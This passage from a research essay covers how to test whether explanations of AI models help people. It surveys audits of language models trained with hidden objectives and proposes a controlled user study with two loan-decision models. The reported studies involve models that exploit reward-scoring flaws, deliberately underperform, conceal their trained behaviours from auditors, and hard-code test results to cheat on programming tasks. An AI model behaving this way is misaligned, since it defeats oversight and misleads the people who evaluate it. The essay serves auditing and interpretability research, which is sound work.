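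Kim and colleagues show a similar case, in which two of their game-playing models choose the same move in the same situation but follow different rules. An observer could predict that move without knowing either rule. Researchers need to know something about both rules to choose situations where the moves will differ, which is easier if they built those rules into the models.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

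An audit comes closer to a real use of explanations. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective, to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI responses during training, and asked four teams to find it. The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders and a technique that makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Three teams found the objective. In another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

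Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a preference for Russia's interests, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The agent could make ten guesses about each model, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right.

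With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. Success rose to 58.0 percent with the best tool, which had a second language model write varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered activations did less well overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered success to 22.3 percent. Success also depended heavily on the training method, averaging 51.3 percent across the tools on the easiest group of models and 22.2 percent on the hardest.

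Researchers should test whether the auditor's conclusion is correct as well as the quality of the evidence, because useful evidence did not always lead to a correct answer. In one experiment, a model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People might use such evidence better, but this experiment can't show that.

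An auditor can also succeed without knowing how a model works inside, since the best tools relied only on its responses. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' gender, age and race in language models that answered medical questions. Similarly, an AI auditor with no access to the models' activations did better the more often their reasoning text openly used the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

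Audits are therefore good tests of whether people can discover what a model does. But researchers need a more controlled task to find out whether an explanation taught people which feature a decision depends on.

### A study with two models

Suppose researchers train two language models to decide on loan applications that each list six facts. The debt model rejects anyone who owes more than $15,000. The address model rejects anyone who lives in the Northside district. In the training applications, debts and addresses vary independently, so each model has to learn its own rule.

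The researchers then choose familiar applications in which everyone who owes more than $15,000 lives in Northside and nobody else does. The two models make the same decision on all of these. In the shifted applications, people with large debts live elsewhere and people with small debts live in Northside, so the two models always disagree. Address is the spurious feature because living in Northside goes with large debts only in the familiar applications.

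Before recruiting anyone, the researchers run three checks:

- Each model follows its rule on at least 95 percent of new applications, the threshold Zhong and colleagues used. The researchers keep only test applications on which both models do so.
- Changing the address doesn't alter the debt model's decision, and changing the debts doesn't alter the address model's.
- Each model writes explanations of its decisions, and the researchers count how often these name the fact it really uses.

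Each participant studies 20 familiar applications and the decisions on them. One group sees no explanations, one sees the debt model's, one sees the address model's, and one sees random explanations that cite other facts in the same style. Everyone then predicts the decisions on 12 new familiar applications and 12 shifted ones, without explanations or feedback. Finally, they choose the fact they think the model relies on and rate their confidence and trust.

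These four groups cover both models under all four conditions: no explanation, the model's own, the other model's, and a random one. Because the two models make identical decisions on the familiar applications, someone who reads the debt model's explanations sees the same material whichever model the study is about. The researchers can therefore score that person's predictions twice, against the debt model for the "own explanation" condition and against the address model for the "other model's explanation" condition.

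Scoring against both models also cancels out people's beliefs about lending. Let d be the share of someone's predictions on shifted applications that follow debts. That person scores d against the debt model and 1 − d against the address model, so the average is always 50 percent, even if the person firmly believes that banks care about debts. Let d₁ be the average share among people who read the debt model's explanations, and d₂ the average among people who read the address model's. Then

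average accuracy with a model's own explanations = ½ · [d₁ + (1 − d₂)]

The average rises above 50 percent only if the two sets of explanations lead people to different predictions, in the right direction.

### What different results would mean

Suppose people without explanations follow debts in 80 percent of their predictions on shifted applications. They would predict 80 percent of these applications correctly for the debt model and 20 percent for the address model. The table gives invented percentages of correct predictions on shifted applications for people who read explanations.

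| What happened | Debt model, own explanations | Address model, own explanations | Debt model, other model's explanations | Address model, other model's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People learned which fact each model uses | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| People relied on shared knowledge | 80 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| A false explanation persuaded people | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 |

In the top row, each model's own explanations raise accuracy, and the other model's explanations lower it. This pattern would show that people had learned which fact the decision depends on.

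In the middle row, the explanations have no effect. People assume any lender cares about debts, so they do well on the debt model and badly on the address model. A study of the debt model alone would report 80 percent accuracy, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that the explanations had taught people how the model decides.

In the bottom row, the address model's explanations falsely cite debts. People believe them and wrongly predict the model's decision on almost every shifted application, but their confidence and trust might still rise. If random explanations also raised trust without improving predictions, the presence of an explanation would have been enough to persuade people.

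Accuracy on new applications of the familiar kind can't distinguish these cases, because debts and address predict the same decision there. The question about which fact the model uses is also weak on its own, because someone who reads "rejected because the applicant lives in Northside" can repeat it. If the same person also predicts that the model will approve an applicant with large debts who lives elsewhere, they have applied what they read to a new case.

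Confidence ratings are worth collecting from experts too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of several versions of SHAP-style explanations with 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts. The interface, model outputs and task stayed the same, so only the explanations differed. Participants' confidence was inflated, and the researchers argue that naivety alone doesn't explain this because many participants knew machine learning well.

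A result in the top row would still not show that people understood all of the model's reasoning. Networks can follow the same rule through different internal mechanisms, and this study tests only whether people can tell which fact matters to the model. A harder version could use two models that rely on the same facts but combine them differently. One such pair is the points model and the matching model, two lending models that SHAP explained identically for one applicant.

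### How many participants?

Suppose the smallest effect worth detecting is that reading a model's own explanations raises people's average accuracy on shifted applications from 50 to 55 percent. By the formula above, d₁ must then exceed d₂ by 10 percentage points.

People's scores will vary widely, because someone who decides that debts matter will probably follow debts every time. If 80 percent of people always followed debts and 20 percent always followed the address, the standard deviation would be √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

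n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4² / 0.1² ≈ 251

Four groups of this size require about 1,000 people, before allowing for those who fail attention checks. Rong and colleagues found that studies with separate groups recruit about 350 people on average. With 350 people split among four groups, the difference between d₁ and d₂ would have to be about 17 points to have the same chance of being detected. Asking each person for more predictions wouldn't help much, since most of the variation is between people.

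This calculation also treats the two models as the only ones of interest. A more general conclusion would require several pairs of models, with different spurious features and training methods, and more participants if the effect varied between pairs.

### Can language models stand in for participants?

Simulated participants would make such a study much cheaper, and they have worked in some cases. Nofshin and colleagues simulated users for three tasks before testing real ones. The simulation correctly predicted which properties of explanations would matter for each task. It also predicted that the value of short explanations would depend on how much effort users could put in. But the simulated users were simple programs with explicit assumptions about learning and memory, not language models, and they most closely matched the people who performed best.

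The evidence on language models is weaker. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) compared a language model's scores for AI responses with 400 judgements from 15 people who used the same written criteria. The correlation was 0.497, so one set of scores accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. In Hong and Roth's experiment, language models gained far more from the explanations than volunteers did. Weak and strong language models can also respond differently, so the result may depend on which one the researchers choose.

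A language model is most useful as a pilot participant. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), people who tried a tool for running studies on simulated participants saw it as a way to test alternative designs and find problems before collecting data. In the loan study, a language model could check whether the explanations contain enough information to predict the shifted decisions. If the model can't predict them, people probably can't either. Researchers would still have to test whether people notice, believe and use that information, and whether the explanations raise their trust, because a language model can't show either.

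### Planted models may be too simple

Training a model to follow a rule can damage its other abilities. Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models that Zhong and colleagues had trained without explanations. On a test of general conversation, these models achieved 85.7 percent of the original model's score. One of them gave no reason when asked to explain a decision. If people learn nothing from such a model, the damage might be the cause.

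A better training method can reduce the damage. Wang and colleagues recommend training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then mixing the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W₀ + q · W₁

Here W₀ is the original model's parameters and W₁ is the parameters of the model with the planted behaviour. In an example with a planted age bias, reducing q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, while values of 0.6 or lower weakened it too much. Moving towards the original model also restored much of the medical accuracy lost during training.

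A planted behaviour can be easier to detect in some models than in others, even when the models behave alike. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models to show one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They then trained other models on the outputs of the first group, adjusting the training so that the habits appeared about equally often in both groups. One tool that describes activations in words identified the habit 41.1 percent of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in the others. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every interpretability method on models built in many different ways.

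Behaviours that nobody planted may be harder still. *Would this change your answer?* tested three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that had helped to find planted behaviours. None helped a language model predict how changes to a prompt would affect naturally occurring behaviours. A planted secret often shows up in the activations as something unrelated to the conversation, but the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools' outputs rarely connected that cause to the behaviour. One tool's outputs stated a cause outright for only 0.6 percent of the prompt changes that affected the behaviour.

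The same work offers a way to study how well people understand natural behaviours. An AI agent looked for unexpected responses and edited the prompts to find their causes, at a cost of only one or two dollars per investigation. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A user study could show people the original exchange, with or without an explanation, and ask whether renaming the inputs would remove the error. But the researchers kept only behaviours with a clear cause that they could test by editing the prompt, so people who did well on these cases might still struggle with behaviours that have several causes or none that anyone can isolate.
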